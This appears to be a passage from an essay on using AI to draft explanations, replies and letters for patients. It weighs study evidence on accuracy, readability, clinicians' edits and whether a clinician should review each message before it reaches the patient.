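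Drafts may still make the work less tiring, as scribes have. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, an earlier Stanford study, clinicians used 20% of the drafts and saved no measurable time, but reported lower workload and less emotional exhaustion. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, told Stanford Medicine (2025) that one attraction of the drafted result comments was not having to "start with a blank page".

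There is much less evidence on letters. Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, found just seven studies of AI-written or AI-simplified clinic letters, and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. In one study, software produced a letter in under a minute, while dictation took almost 11 minutes. But the study used only four scripted consultations, and a doctor would still have to check the letter. Most of the AI letters required a reading age of 18 or more, while most of the human ones suited readers aged 12 to 15, so a doctor would have to simplify most of the AI letters before sending them to patients.

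### What clinicians and patients can each check

An explanation for a patient is in one respect easier to check than a note, because the original report is on the screen and the clinician can compare the two line by line. A clinician editing a scribe's draft has just heard the conversation but may have no written record to compare it with.

Clinicians have more trouble judging whether a patient will understand an explanation than whether it is accurate, because they know the terms too well to notice all the ones that need explaining. Clinicians and lay readers had different complaints in Sun and colleagues' study, so a hospital that asks only doctors to approve explanations will probably catch some factual mistakes but miss much of what patients find vague or irrelevant. The hospital could ask patients to test the standard wording in advance, since they can't review every explanation before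 it goes out.

Patients can also correct statements about their own lives. Patients in Roberts and Partridge's study disputed 24 statements in the two sets of letters, such as the date their symptoms began or a claim that they had not been short of breath. Roberts and Partridge suggested dictating letters in front of the patient, who could then correct mistakes immediately. But patients can't check from memory a statement about what a scan showed, which is what they need someone to explain.

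If a patient pastes a report into a chatbot at home, no clinician edits the answer. Babylon could rely on its GPs to correct drafts before anyone else used them, but the maker of a chatbot has to assume that patients will act on its first answer.

### Diagnoses, reasons and next steps

Babylon's drafts left the diagnosis and treatment advice for the clinician to write. If software left these out of an explanation for a patient and nobody added them, the patient would miss the most important information. Nankervis and colleagues found that patients who did not know whether they needed follow-up were more anxious than those who did, so leaving out the next step can do harm.

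Patients also want reasons. A lay reader in Sun and colleagues' study, for example, asked why doctors had chosen to monitor the cancer. The report may not include the reason, and software that supplies a plausible one could be wrong about why that team made its decision.

Language models readily supply such judgements. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared clinicians' replies to patients' messages with drafts by three small language models. They tested the models with a basic instruction and again after training them on pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives the share of replies that contained each kind of statement:

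| Kind of statement | Clinicians | Models, basic instruction | Models, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Models without the extra training gave opinions where a clinician would often have asked a question first. The training largely corrected this, so developers can limit what software says without banning whole subjects.

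Rules about content also have to cover individual words and small details. Some of Sun and colleagues' lay readers objected to ChatGPT's statement that a treatment "aims to cure it completely", because the wording could mislead patients. Sheldon and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT called every complication of cosmetic surgery "rare", including wound infection, which follows 16% of breast reductions. In another study, ChatGPT added details to orthopaedic letters, such as dates for removing a plaster cast, and these were sometimes wrong.

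Babylon's rule could be adapted. The clinician would enter the diagnosis, the next step and a brief reason, and the software would put them into plain language without adding diagnoses, steps or reasons of its own. This would take more of the clinician's time than approving a finished draft, but it would leave the decisions to the clinician.

### Adapting to two people

Clinicians differ as much in how they write to patients as Babylon's GPs did in how they used drafts. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians judged whether replies were usable as drafts. When several physicians judged the same reply, their agreement was 0.012 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what chance would produce.

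Seegmiller and colleagues measured how much of a draft a particular clinician would keep. Suppose the draft has *D* sentences, the reply the clinician wants to send has *R*, and *M* sentences match. The score is 2*M* / (*D* + *R*), which is 1 if the draft is exactly what the clinician wanted. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detailed prompt, scored 0.26. The researchers interpret this as reducing the clinician's edits by about a quarter.

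But the comparison is with a useless draft, which the clinician would have to delete before writing the whole reply, rather than with a blank page. Going by the model's average results, a clinician who wants to send ten sentences would get a draft of about 21, keep four, delete 17 and write six. Deleting is quick, so the draft may still save time, but the clinician has to read about 21 sentences to avoid writing four.

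Clinicians may also be happy to send a draft that differs from what they would have written, so the score may make drafts look worse than they are. According to Dartmouth, doctors who work with Timothy Burdick, one of the researchers, say drafts cut the time they spend on shorter messages by about 25%.

When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24, so the best model predicted what a clinician would write about as well as a colleague did. Newer models may do better, but to improve much they would have to learn how each clinician writes.

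The patient's preferences matter at least as much as the doctor's, and software that copies the doctor's style could make an explanation worse for the patient. One doctor in Sun and colleagues' workshop said that "you subconsciously change the tone to suit the patients" when writing letters. Not all patients want the simplest version. In Roberts and Partridge's study, 36 of 62 patients wanted both the letter written to them and the one to the GP, 13 wanted only their own, and 13 wanted only the GP's.

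Sheldon and colleagues suggest that the specialist could write a detailed letter to the GP and AI could produce a plain one for the patient. This would suit most of the patients and GPs in the 2006 study, but the doctor would have to make sure that the two letters agreed. The review found no study that had tested the idea.

### A hidden clinician who explains

Babylon's Wizard-of-Oz study could use an actor as the patient, but a similar test of an explanation tool needs real patients because its designers have to learn what patients misunderstand. The patients could read a mock report and type questions into what looks like a chatbot, while a hidden clinician answers.

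Such a test could show cheaply whether patients ask more questions when the explanation invites them to, as Murtagh and colleagues' recordings suggest they might. Designers could also try several tones before training or prompting a model. After the test, they could ask each participant what the report meant and what they should do next.

As at Babylon, researchers would learn little about the software's safety from a test in which a competent clinician secretly writes the answers. If they used participants' own results to make the test more realistic, they would also have to consider whether it is fair to let a worried patient believe a machine is answering.

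### Should a clinician review every explanation?

Most researchers in this field think a clinician should check AI-written messages before they go to patients. Sheldon and colleagues found no evidence to support sending AI-written letters unsupervised, and none of their seven studies had assessed how much harm errors might cause. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after comparing replies to 51 messages from cancer patients, although clinicians rated replies from two models run by the hospital above drafts from Epic, the hospital's record system. Burdick told Today's Hospitalist that he could not foresee a time when software would answer patients "without a clinician editing it first". The doctors and patients in Sun and colleagues' workshop also wanted clinicians to check the text.

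Clinicians who review explanations sometimes miss errors, but their review can also reassure patients. Sharp recalled patients saying of his comments on their results, "it makes me feel so much better". Part of the comfort may come from knowing that their doctor has looked at the result, which even a well-written automatic explanation would not offer.

However, patients may not want to wait for review, and clinicians may not have time to do it. Watson and colleagues cite an estimate that the average GP already spends 1.5 to 2 hours a day reviewing test results. Clinicians in *Where is this coming from?* (2026), a study of care around childbirth, said they had too little time set aside for patients' messages. *User-Centered System Design for Communicating Clinical Laboratory Test Results* notes that patients often struggle to reach a physician for a timely explanation.

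Patients are also impatient for their test results. OpenNotes, which promotes patients' access to their records, summarises a study of more than 968,000 test results at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. While waiting, patients refreshed the portal for 26% of all results and 39% of the most sensitive ones, such as biopsies. Someone who keeps checking for a biopsy result is unlikely to wait to read it until a doctor has approved an explanation.

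Without an automatic explanation, many patients look for one elsewhere. In the US portal survey, 40% of those who sought more information about a result searched the internet, where nobody had checked the answer against their report. About one in eight of those who had looked at a result said no clinician had contacted them about it. Without an unreviewed automatic explanation, these patients may get a worse one or none.

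An explanation could make care safer by helping a patient understand that a result is abnormal and phone the practice when nobody else has noticed. Nankervis and colleagues cite US research in which between 7% and 62% of laboratory tests had no follow-up, depending on the study. This benefit is plausible, but none of these studies measured it, and a falsely reassuring explanation would make care less safe.

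A clinician can sometimes review an explanation and still give it to the patient quickly. In *Feasibility of real-time capture of routine clinical data*, 53 patients received a written report straight after their consultation, and 49 of them found this more useful than waiting for a letter in the post. A doctor could also check an AI explanation straight after the consultation, while the patient is there to ask about it, but this does not help when a result arrives days later.

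Clinicians' existing habits suggest a compromise for those results. They already use one-way messages for normal results and prefer to talk to patients about serious ones, and US doctors in Nankervis and colleagues' review were willing to release normal results automatically. Software could immediately explain normal results and define terms, while a clinician handled anything that needed a decision. When a patient can already read a serious result online, an immediate explanation might be better than leaving them with only the report until the doctor calls, provided the explanation is limited to the report's content and clearly marked as unchecked.

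However, a clinician may need to explain even a normal result. One patient described by Watson and colleagues, a woman over 75 with joint symptoms, phoned for her blood test results, and the receptionist told her that everything was fine and no further action was needed. The message was accurate, but she still did not know what was wrong with her joints.
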